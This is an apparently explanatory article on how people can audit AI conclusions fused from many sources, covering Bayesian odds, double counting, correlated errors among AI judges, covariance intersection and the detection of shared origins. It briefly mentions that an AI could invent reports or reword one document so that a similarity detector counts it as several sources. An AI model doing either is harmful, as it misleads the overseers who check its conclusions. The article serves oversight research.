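# How people can audit conclusions that an AI draws from many different sources

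## What is a fused conclusion, and can it be sound when no single source supports it?

A fused conclusion is a judgment that someone draws from several sources together when none of them supports it sufficiently alone. For example, a doctor might combine a scan and a blood count to diagnose a disease that neither test establishes. AI systems now routinely produce such conclusions for both specialists and the public. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested Google's AI Overview and AI Mode, and OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, on 268 questions. It asked each for a single paragraph that weighed the whole body of evidence, including contradictions. Armed forces want such conclusions too. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* that Maven, a system the US military uses to analyse its data, has replaced "six, eight, ten"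 older ones.

Checking a cited fact is easier than checking a conclusion drawn from several sources. If an AI system writes that a chemical plant opened in 1994 and cites the company register, a reader can check the date in the register. But if the system writes that the plant is probably making a banned chemical and cites five documents, the reader can confirm that it quoted all five correctly and still not know whether to believe the conclusion, because the conclusion doesn't appear in any of them.

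Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, built miniature cases of this for an experiment on AI agents. Each memo described a fictional company's revenue in pieces: one segment as a plain figure, another as a percentage of that figure, another as growth over the previous quarter. The agent had to give total revenue, which appeared nowhere in the memo. (There, at least, arithmetic gives the right answer. Most fused conclusions come with nothing so convenient.)

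A *source* is a person, document, sensor, dataset or model that supplies a *report*, which is one item of information as it reaches whoever combines the evidence. A report's *origin* is the first observation or document from which it derives, which Bara calls an evidence root. A newspaper story and a police file are two sources, but they share an origin if both rely on the same witness.

The *overseer* is the person responsible for accepting or rejecting the AI's conclusion. Human oversight usually involves other people too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists operators who monitor single outputs, domain experts who review borderline cases, developers who study a system's behaviour over time, and compliance officers who monitor how the others communicate. The overseer here is closest to the operator or the domain expert, because the task is to decide on a single conclusion. An *audit* checks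 whether the evidence justifies the conclusion and its stated confidence. It can rightly pass a conclusion that later turns out to be false, because good evidence is sometimes misleading.

*Scalable oversight* covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two versions of the idea. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked how to use limited human oversight well, while in 2022 Bowman and colleagues were concerned with systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors. Fused conclusions raise both problems, because there is too much to read and combining the sources may take more skill than the reader has.

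### Five weak reports about a chemical plant

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a plant makes a banned chemical. Before they see any reports, they put the probability at 10%, called the *prior*, because about one in ten plants of this type makes one.

The first report is that the plant has ordered a particular ingredient. Suppose 60% of plants that make the banned chemical order this ingredient, and 20% of other plants order it too, because it has lawful uses. The report is therefore three times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and this factor of 3 is its *likelihood ratio*.

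Among 1,000 plants, 100 make the chemical and 900 do not. Sixty of the 100 order the ingredient, and so do 180 of the 900. So of the 240 plants that order it, 60 make the chemical, or 25%. This is the *posterior*, the probability after taking the evidence into account. The report has raised the inspectors' estimate from 10% to 25%, but the plant still probably doesn't make the chemical.

Odds make the same calculation shorter. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one guilty plant for every nine innocent ones. Bayes' rule, which University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out in this form for forensic scientists, is then a single multiplication:

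$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

Three times 1 to 9 is 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is 25% again.

Four more reports of different kinds arrive: a satellite image of new exhaust scrubbers, a former employee's statement, a chemical trace in the river downstream, and a jump in the plant's electricity use at night. Each also has a likelihood ratio of 3. If all five reports are independent, in a sense explained below, the inspectors multiply the odds by 3 for each one.

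| Reports so far | Odds that the plant makes the chemical | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

A conclusion can be sound even when no single source supports it. Any one of these reports would leave the inspectors only 25% confident, but all five together justify 96% confidence. An overseer would be wrong to reject the conclusion just because none of the five supports it alone.

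The table is misleading in one respect, because the second report moves the probability by 25 points and the fifth by only 6, although both have exactly the same strength. Taking logarithms of the odds fixes this, because multiplying ratios then becomes adding. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, calls each factor of two one bit, so five independent reports with a ratio of 2 add five bits and lift an even chance to 97%. On that scale the inspectors start at −3.17 bits, each report adds 1.58, and they finish at about +4.75. These *log-odds* are better than probabilities for auditing a conclusion, since a report adds the same amount whether it arrives first or last.

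Everything in the table depends on *conditional independence*, which means that once the truth is fixed, one report's errors give no information about another's. Independent reports still tend to agree because the same fact lies behind them, but they must have no other connection. For example, among the plants that don't make the banned chemical, those that order the ingredient must be no more likely than the others to fit scrubbers.

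That could fail. Suppose innocent plants mostly buy the ingredient to make a lawful pesticide, and pesticide production needs scrubbers too. Then perhaps 60% of the 180 innocent plants with orders have scrubbers, instead of 20%. That is 108 innocent plants with scrubbers, alongside 36 of the 60 guilty ones. So 36 of the 144 plants with both orders and scrubbers are guilty, which is 25%, the same share as before the inspectors looked at the satellite image.

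### Reports that are useless apart

The five reports give *additive* support because each makes the conclusion a little more likely. Evidence can also give *interlocking* support, where pieces that show almost nothing separately are strong together. Suppose the inspectors obtain a shipping manifest that lists container 4471 as leaving the plant on 3 March. Plants ship containers all the time, so the manifest alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 and changes nothing. The inspectors also obtain a customs log in which an officer recorded that container 4471 held the banned chemical. Alone, the log shows that somebody shipped the chemical but doesn't connect it to this plant rather than hundreds of others, so its ratio is also close to 1. Together, the two records nearly prove that this plant shipped the chemical.

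The word "nearly" is needed because clerks mistype numbers and a plant may forward somebody else's goods. Suppose the match between the two documents is 243 times more probable if the plant makes the chemical than if it doesn't. Five additive reports that each multiply the odds by 3 have the same combined effect, so the pair also takes the inspectors to odds of 27 to 1, or 96%. But losing one of the five reports would lower that to 90%, while losing the manifest would return it to 10%. An overseer who sees only "96%" can't tell which case applies.

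Multiplying the separate ratios also fails here, since 1 times 1 is 1. The rule that always works is to judge each new report in light of those already in hand. Given that container 4471 left this plant's gate, the customs entry is 243 times as probable if the plant makes the chemical as it is if the plant does not. Ignoring the relations between reports often makes people overconfident, which is the usual worry, but when the evidence interlocks, it makes them miss the conclusion altogether.

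Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, calls the extreme form of this *synergy*. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses the standard example, the exclusive-or. If you toss two fair coins, seeing only one gives you zero bits of information about whether they landed differently. Seeing both gives you one bit, which is the complete answer. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) uses the same example to show that sources together can hold information that none of them contains alone.

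In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) showed how to separate information that sources provide only in combination from redundancy, where several sources carry the same information. An older measure mixed the two and could be negative. For two sources, the decomposition has four parts: what both contain, what only the first contains, what only the second contains, and what appears only when the two are considered together.

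The mapping onto the inspectors' evidence is only approximate. Williams and Beer measure redundancy by the least that any source reveals about each outcome, so they treat two independent reports of equal strength as wholly redundant and count whatever the pair adds as synergy. Few inspectors would call two independent witnesses redundant. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* distinguishes, as inspectors would want, between sources that give the same information and sources that only give the same amount of it.

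*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) develops a measure on the condition that nobody can tell whether synergy is present from how each source relates to the answer separately. The coin example shows why. An overseer who checks how well each report supports the conclusion on its own will never find interlocking support, however carefully they read. Consistent with this, Bara defines a report's contribution as the information it adds about the truth, given the reports already admitted. That includes both the information unique to the report and the information that becomes available only when the report is combined with the others. The customs log is therefore worth almost everything to an inspector who has the manifest and nothing to one who doesn't.

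### What an audit must establish

For the 96% to deserve belief, four things have to be true:

1. The reports are genuine.
2. Their relations to one another are known.
3. The system weighed them correctly.
4. Nothing important is missing.

A report is genuine if somebody or something really made the observation and nobody forged or altered it on the way. With AI systems, the model may also have invented the report. Additive support can withstand some fake reports. If two of the five plant reports are fake, the other three still justify 75%. But a single fake is enough to break interlocking support, so anyone who wanted to frame the plant would do better to forge one manifest than one employee's statement.

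Relations between sources are harder to judge, because the reports themselves don't show them. Bara describes three analysts who predict that a firm will default. One has examined the audited accounts, another has payment data from the firm's banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, all taken from a single credit-rating report. The two groups' votes look identical. If the five plant reports also repeated one observation, they would justify 25%, not 96%. Financial auditors have long treated independence as part of good evidence. As *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) summarises their standards, corroboration means support from independent and consistent sources, because evidence of different origins is harder to manipulate than evidence from one channel.

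When an overseer doesn't know how sources are related, it seems right to leave the question open rather than assume they are independent. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It notes that an AI answer can cite a passage that does support it and still omit a relationship between sources that changes how a reader should take the answer. Under its specification, a relationship with incomplete evidence stays marked as unresolved and never counts as independence. This rule is demanding because it requires a record of where each report came from. So far, Zhou and colleagues have tested only whether software applies their rules consistently, on synthetic cases.

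Misjudging either the likelihood ratios or the prior can distort the conclusion. If each plant report deserved a ratio of 2 instead of 3, five of them would justify 78%. At 4 each, they would justify 99%. Small misjudgments compound because every report repeats them. The prior matters as much. If only one plant in a hundred makes the chemical, the same five reports, at 3 each, would justify only 71%. Arbital gives a more extreme example, an HIV screening test with a likelihood ratio of 500 in a population where one person in 100,000 is infected. Someone who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of having the virus. Exact figures are rarely available, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that upper and lower bounds on the prior and the ratios can be enough, and that strong evidence can turn wide bounds on the prior into narrow bounds on the conclusion.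 An overseer can often just check whether the decision would change anywhere within the plausible range.

The missing information may be a report or an explanation that nobody thought of. Suppose a surprise inspection found nothing, and that this result was ten times more probable if the plant is innocent. Including it would cut the odds of guilt from 27 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that evidence that defeats every rival on the list need not make the survivor probable, because a hypothesis not on the list might fit the evidence even better. In the lawful pesticide example, suppose the inspectors worked out their ratios of 3 by comparison with ordinary plants, but one plant in ten makes the pesticide and is as likely as a guilty plant to give rise to all five reports. The probability that this plant makes the banned chemical is then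 49%, even though every report is genuine and every ratio is correct for the comparison the inspectors made.

### The objection that nobody can read it all

A person can check a conclusion drawn from five reports, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has led safety audits of AI systems, doubts that anything similar is possible at the scale on which armed forces use them. In remarks that appear in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, Khlaaf argues that when a model draws a conclusion from thousands of data points, no human could sift through them to determine whether the output was wrong, and that people who double-check AI work will not catch every mistake. A companion page from the institute adds that the problem grows as systems rely on more data. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than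 humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

The arithmetic makes the objection stronger than Khlaaf's version of it. Suppose there are a hundred independent reports about the plant, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Any one report would raise the inspectors' probability from 10% to about 11%, and all hundred together would raise it to 99.9%. An overseer with unlimited time could read them all and learn very little, because nobody can tell by reading a document whether its ratio is 1.1 or 1.0. If every ratio is 1.0, the reports provide no evidence at all. Interlocking support is also hard to check by reading, because a thousand reports contain 499,500 pairs, any of which might fit together as the manifest and the log do. Professional training doesn't remove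 these difficulties. *Frontiers in FinTech* cites research in which auditors' consistency checks suffered under time pressure and heavy information load.

An audit does not have to involve reading everything, which is what Khlaaf's argument is about. Finding the manifest and the log among a thousand files is a huge search, but once a system has named the two documents, an overseer can compare the container numbers in a minute. For the hundred faint reports, an overseer might instead check how often the system has been right when it relied on similar reports. It is much less clear how far such methods go in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds progress on scalable oversight protocols in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production and no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI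 output.

A system that points to its best evidence helps an overseer least with the requirement that nothing important is missing. The overseer can confirm in a minute that two container numbers match, but somebody or something has to go through all 998 other files to confirm that none of them records a clean inspection.

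## What happens when several sources share one origin?

The inspectors reached 96% by treating the five reports about the plant as independent. Suppose they now learn that nobody looked at the plant's order book or its electricity meter. The reports about the ingredient and the night-time power both came from the former employee, who had already given a statement. If the employee made the story up, all three reports are false, and once the inspectors have the statement, the other two add nothing. So they have three independent reports: the employee's story, the satellite image and the chemical trace in the river. Three reports justify 75%, not 96%. If the image and the chemical trace were also second-hand versions of the employee's story, all five would count as one report, which justifies 25%.

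*Double counting* means treating reports that share an origin or errors as separate confirmations. The error grows with each retelling counted. If an AI system found the employee's story on ten websites and multiplied ten factors of 3, it would put the probability at 99.98%, when the evidence still justified only 25%.

### How many independent reports is a group worth?

Most related reports fall somewhere between pure copies and fully independent accounts. To measure these cases, suppose *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, such as the plant's monthly output. Each estimate has an error with variance *v*, which is the average squared error if the estimates are unbiased. Any two errors have a correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

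The inspectors average the *n* estimates. The variance of a sum is the sum of the *n* separate variances plus *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs, each equal to *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = \frac{v\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

Averaging *m* independent estimates would give a variance of *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of reports*, the number of independent reports that would be just as informative:

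$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reports. As the number of reports *n* grows, the equivalent number of independent reports *m* approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, then, no number of reports is worth more than 2 independent ones.

| Reports | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 | Worth at r = 0.9 |
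|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| Limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

The idea is old. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Bara traces the formula itself to survey sampling. (It also works in the other direction. If one source tends to err high when another errs low, *r* is negative and the group is worth more than *n* reports.)

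If the five plant reports had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as much as 1.7 independent reports and would justify a probability of about 41%. The figure of 1.7 is exact only for numerical measurements that all agree and whose errors follow a bell curve and are equally correlated, but it is a fair approximation for yes-or-no reports.

### Copies, repeated readings and new observations

The chemical trace came from one bottle of river water. If the laboratory emails its result to ten offices, the inspectors have ten copies of the same result. If ten technicians each test that bottle, the inspectors have ten repeated readings. Averaging them evens out the technicians' mistakes but can't correct for a dirty bottle. If the inspectors get samples from ten bottles filled on separate days, they have ten new observations, but even those may share an error if a farm upstream uses a similar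 chemical.

Bara's model covers all three cases. A document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds a further error with variance ν². If the readers' errors are independent, the average of *m* readings of one document has the variance

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{m}$$

For copies, ν² is zero and the variance stays at σ² however many there are. For repeated readings, the variance falls towards σ² but never below it. If each of *m* readers has a separate document with its own independent error, the variance is (σ² + ν²)/*m*, which falls towards zero as *m* grows. The correlation between two readings of one document is σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of a report's error variance that comes from the document. Putting this correlation into the formula for the effective number reproduces the model exactly. A more general theorem, which doesn't depend on bell curves, is that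 no processing of a document can yield more information about the world than the document contains.

### Thirty-two AI readers of one memo

Bara tested the model on the revenue memos described earlier, using more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each fictional company's true revenue was drawn from a distribution centred on 500. Its memo implied a total that differed from the true revenue by a random error with a standard deviation of 50. Agents read the memo and estimated the revenue, often making mistakes of their own. Bara then pooled their estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

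The interval contained the truth in 94.0% of 300 cases when each memo had one report, but in only 26.3% when 32 reports on the same memo were pooled as if they were independent. With 32 reports, the typical error was about five and a half times as large as the stated uncertainty implied.

The overconfidence came from the reports' shared origin, not from the difficulty of pooling many reports. Bara tested this by fixing the number of reports at 16 and varying the number of memos behind them. With one memo, pooling the reports as independent gave intervals that contained the truth 40.0% of the time. With 16 memos whose errors were independent, the figure was 92.7%, the same as for a method that took into account which reports shared a memo.

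Even the method that accounted for the shared memo lost coverage as the number of reports on one memo rose from 1 to 32, falling to 85.0% at worst. It assumed that each agent made its own independent reading errors. If that were true, averaging 32 readings would have cut the variance by about two thirds, but the variance fell by less than a fifth.

The agents were all copies of one model, so they tended to misread the same memo in the same way. If the model tends to apply a percentage in a certain memo to the wrong segment, asking it 32 times will mostly produce the same mistake. On a separate set of 100 fictional companies, Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.719. With the memo's own error included, the correlation between two reports is about 0.81. By the formula, 32 readings with independent errors would have been as informative as 2.8 independent reports, but these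 32 were only as informative as 1.2. When Bara allowed for the correlation, coverage returned to between 94.0% and 95.3%.

Bara tried this correction only after the simpler model had failed, although the correction's parameters came from data not used in the evaluation. The experiment also used only one small model, which was unreliable at arithmetic, and one kind of invented memo. The general pattern should be more likely to hold for other agents than the exact figure of 0.719.

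Studies of AI judging panels, in which several models each give a verdict on the same item, suggest that using models from different companies helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from or contradicted the other, and checked their answers against the majority answer of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more like them could never bring the total above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

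Some questions are harder than others, which would make the models' errors coincide even if the models were unrelated. Kohli controlled for this by grouping the questions by how much the people disagreed on them, and found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

Better models don't necessarily have more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was only 1.41 independent judges. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven had an effective number of 3.8. Yet the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with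 91.5% for the mixed panel. The effective number measures how much separate evidence a panel provides, not how accurate its judges are, so a few accurate judges can still outperform a larger, more independent panel.

Varying the prompt does even less than varying the model to make AI judges' errors independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined models and prompts into 21 judges. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and all 21 judges together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

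### The opposite mistake

Keeping only one report from each origin is right for copies, but it loses information when later reports add something. In the river example, it would discard nine technicians' tests of the bottle, which might have exposed a mistake by the first technician.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the loss exactly. In their set-up, two sources report on a hidden yes-or-no fact, each through three reports, and any single report is right 65% of the time. The only thing that varies is how strongly one source's reports share their errors. When all three agree, they are together worth this many independent reports:

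| Error correlation within a source | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Effective-number formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 1.88 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula's values are a little too high in the middle rows because it assumes bell-shaped errors, but these reports can only be right or wrong.

A rule that counts only each source's first report gives the correct probabilities in the bottom row. In the top row, where the reports share only a label, its probabilities differ from the correct ones by about 21 percentage points (the root of the average squared difference). At a correlation of 0.3, the gap is still 15 points. Part of the error arises because a source's first report may disagree with most of its others. Using the majority of each source's reports, while still counting each source once, reduces the two gaps to about 14 and 7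 points. Shao and colleagues also found that telling a language model to count each source once improved some models' answers and worsened others'.

Suppose five people independently observed the chemical plant and all spoke to the same news agency. An overseer who saw the agency's name on all five reports and counted them as one report would assign a probability of 25% when the evidence justified 96%, an error as large as the one double counting produces.

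### Information that comes back to its sender

In the cases so far, reports have moved only away from their origin. When people or machines also talk to each other, a report can return to the person who made it.

Suppose two inspectors, Ruth and Omar, each give a conclusion a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then receives one independent report with a likelihood ratio of 3. Ruth tells Omar that her evidence multiplies the odds by 3. He combines it with his own to get a factor of 9, which correctly brings the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. He then tells Ruth that his evidence multiplies the odds by 9. If she doesn't realize that this already includes her report, she multiplies it by 3 again and gets 27, or odds of 3 to 1. If she passes the 27 back to Omar and he multiplies it by his 9, he gets 243, or odds of 27 to 1. That is a probability of 96%, which would take five independent reports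 to justify, and they have only two.

Engineers call this *data incest*. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) defines it as an agent naively reusing other agents' actions that the agent itself could have set off. In the terms of *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013), two paths lead from Ruth's first opinion to her later one, one through her own memory and one through Omar, and both carry her first observation.

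Double-counted evidence can be removed if the record shows where it was repeated. Ruth knows that Omar's factor of 9 includes her own 3, so she can divide by 3 to remove it. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) works through a larger case, with two agents and four rounds of messages, in which one early estimate would count three times in a later one. The agent making the later estimate adds the two newest estimates and subtracts the early one, which removes the duplication completely. This works only because that agent also received the early estimate directly. Without that link, the agent has nothing to subtract and can't remove the duplication exactly.

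### Combining estimates when nobody knows the correlation

In a large network, nobody may be able to tell which observations went into which estimates. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the example of cars, pedestrians' phones and roadside stations that exchange estimates of where everything is. Engineers use *covariance intersection* for such cases, a deliberately cautious rule that Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997.

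Suppose two sensors estimate the same number, with values *x*₁ and *x*₂ and error variances *P*₁ and *P*₂. The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its variance. If the errors are independent, the combined precision is the sum of the two precisions. Covariance intersection replaces the sum with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad x = P\left(\frac{\omega}{P_1}\,x_1 + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}\,x_2\right)$$

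The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the user chooses it to make the combined variance *P* as small as possible.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) considers two sensors that each have a variance of 1. If they are independent, combining them properly gives a variance of 0.5. If one is a copy of the other, the variance is still 1. Covariance intersection gives 1 in both cases, so adding the second sensor never lowers the reported variance. When the variances are 1 and 4, the best choice is to give all the weight to the better sensor (ω = 1).

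Covariance intersection can improve on a single sensor when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose two radars locate a ship. One has a variance of 1 east–west and 4 north–south, and the other has the reverse. With equal weights, the combined precision (the inverse of variance) in each direction is half of 1 plus half of ¼, or 0.625, which gives a variance of 1.6. The total over both directions is 3.2, compared with 5 for either radar alone. If the radars were known to be independent, the combined total would be 1.6. Forsling and colleagues also find, in a similar example, that the cautious variance is exactly twice the optimal one.

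In return, the combined estimate is guaranteed not to understate its uncertainty, whatever the correlation, as long as neither sensor understates its own. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other rule gives a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more estimates, a rule with a tighter bound may exist.

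This caution loses more precision as the number of independent sources grows. A hundred equally good independent sensors would cut the variance from 1 to 0.01, but covariance intersection would still give 1, so the stated margin of error would be ten times too wide. The guarantee is about numerical estimates, but applying the same weighting to the plant's likelihood ratios would give each of the five reports a weight of one fifth. Their combined factor would be 3, and the inspectors would stay at 25% even if the reports were independent and the correct figure was 96%.

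That is probably too cautious for most decisions, and knowing a little about the sources can remove much of the excess caution. If the inspectors knew only that the river sample was independent of the employee, they could count it in full and be cautious about the other four, which would give odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. More generally, Bara recommends adding up the evidence where sources are known to be independent, modeling the dependence where it is known, and keeping the cautious rules for the rest.

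### The ondansetron trials

In all these examples, the double-counted reports are typical, so the main harm is false confidence. In practice, the reports people repeat may be the most striking ones, and then double counting also changes the answer.

Ondansetron is a drug that prevents vomiting after surgery. Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis*, searched for every full report of a randomised trial of it in surgical patients and found 84 reports. Nine of the trials had appeared in 23 reports, with no clear statement in any of them that the same patients appeared elsewhere. The trials included 8,645 patients who had received the drug, but counting each report as a separate trial gave 11,980.

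To measure the effect, they pooled the results for the most duplicated comparison, a 4 mg injection against a placebo. They calculated the *number needed to treat*, which is how many patients must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one of them. A lower number means a more effective drug.

| Reports pooled | Number needed to treat | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trials published once | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 |
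| 3 trials that others republished, originals only | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| All 19 original reports | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 |
| All 19 originals and 6 duplicates | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

The duplicates narrowed the interval because they made the number of patients look larger than it was. They also lowered the estimated number needed to treat from 6.4 to 4.9, because the republished trials were the ones in which the drug had done best. Tramèr and colleagues call this a 23% overestimate, based on the fall in the number needed to treat. Based on the number of patients helped, the overestimate was roughly 31%, since the drug seemed to spare about 20 in every hundred instead of 16.

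The bias isn't always so large. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found duplicates in 6.9% of the pooled analyses it examined. It had enough data to recalculate two of the affected analyses. In one, the duplicates raised the average effect from 2.01 to 2.14, and in the other they made no difference.

To prevent this, Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, now requires reviewers to gather all the reports of a study and treat them as one study, according to *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology*. Reviewers can only do this if they notice that two reports describe the same patients, which was hard with ondansetron. Four pairs of reports on identical trials had no author in common. One trial appeared in two languages, and other duplicates gave different numbers of patients or described a different anaesthetic.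 The manufacturer's list of trials didn't separate originals from duplicates, and some authors never answered when Tramèr and colleagues wrote to ask. While Tramèr's team was writing up its results, a peer-reviewed journal published another large ondansetron trial with the same data as a report from two years earlier, without referring to that report.

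## Can shared origins be detected from the reports alone?

To correct for a shared origin, an overseer has to know which reports share one, but often has only the reports to go on. Comparing them can help, since two reports with the same paragraphs probably have the same author. But Bara proved that no method that relies only on the reports can be right in every case.

### Why no rule can always be right

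Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false, and any single report about it is right 70% of the time. We receive two reports that the statement is true.

If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing, and the probability that the statement is true stays at 0.70. If the reports are independent, they are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Since they agree, one of these has happened, so the probability that the statement is true is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

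A rule that uses only the reports has the same input in both cases: two reports of "true" and the 70% figure. It must therefore give the same answer in both. The correct answers are 0.145 apart, so the best compromise is the midpoint, about 0.772, which is wrong by 0.072 either way. Any other answer is further from one of the two. For reports that are right with probability *p*, the unavoidable error is

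$$\delta(p) = \frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2\,[\,p^2+(1-p)^2\,]}$$

Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average error in at least one of the cases is still this large.

More reports make the problem worse. The five reports about the chemical plant justify 25% if they are copies and 96% if they are independent, so any single answer is wrong by at least 36 percentage points in one of the two cases.

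Knowing how common copying is would help. If half of all such pairs were copies, the best answer for two agreeing reports would be 0.753. That would be right on average, but too high for every pair of copies and too low for every independent pair.

The theorem applies to reports that are identical in both cases. Real reports usually differ in wording and detail, and those differences may hold clues to where the reports came from. Experiments are needed to find out how good those clues are.

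### Wording is a poor guide

One common method is to group reports with similar texts and count each group as one source. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Bara tested a detector of this kind on the revenue memos. For each of 200 fictional companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four independent ones. Bara then replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, either similar across the four reports or varied, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. Varying the wording raised the average number of sources the detector counted by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

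The second figure was almost inevitable because the stock text took nothing from the memos. Bara calls the design a deliberately artificial stress test. The error rates are more useful. The detector wrongly merged 62% of report pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 85% of pairs that came from the same memo but had varied wording. Bara tried every possible similarity threshold, and at least one of these error rates was always 85% or higher.

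An AI system that rephrases one document several times could therefore make it look like several sources to such a detector. Ordinary reports may or may not be this misleading.

### How much news is copied?

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) looked for copies among 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They split the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words and linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least about 60% of their combined runs. This linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so left out many near-copies.

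Metales and colleagues classified 150 of the linked pairs:

| Why the two articles matched | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Syndicated material from elsewhere | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

All 27 errors came from standard text such as login pages. Ignoring any line that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of genuine matches from 82% to 97% and left the 18.9% figure unchanged. An AI assistant drafted these labels, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether a pair was dependent.

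Fewer than half of the genuine pairs were agency stories, the copies a reader is most likely to recognise. Shared ownership is harder to spot because the two newspapers may have different names and neither article has to mention the connection.

Copies also reach people through AI search. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had already passed a correctness check. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web pages that traced back to the same origin. A reader who checked each citation in these answers would have found support each time, but the answers had fewer independent sources than links.

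### Detecting a rewritten story

Matching runs of words works well on copied text but fails when the text is reworded. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles the way client newspapers edit agency stories, removing the credit, the first line and the last 30%. Their detector still linked 92% of the edited articles to the originals, but it linked none of the 600 versions produced when three AI models rewrote the same articles.

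For rewrites they devised an *entity-novelty test*. A rewriter changes the phrasing but tends to keep the names, dates and numbers, while a reporter who covers the event independently usually finds another witness or another figure. If *E*(*o*) is the set of such items in the earlier report and *E*(*r*) the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is the share of its items that are new:

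$$N = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

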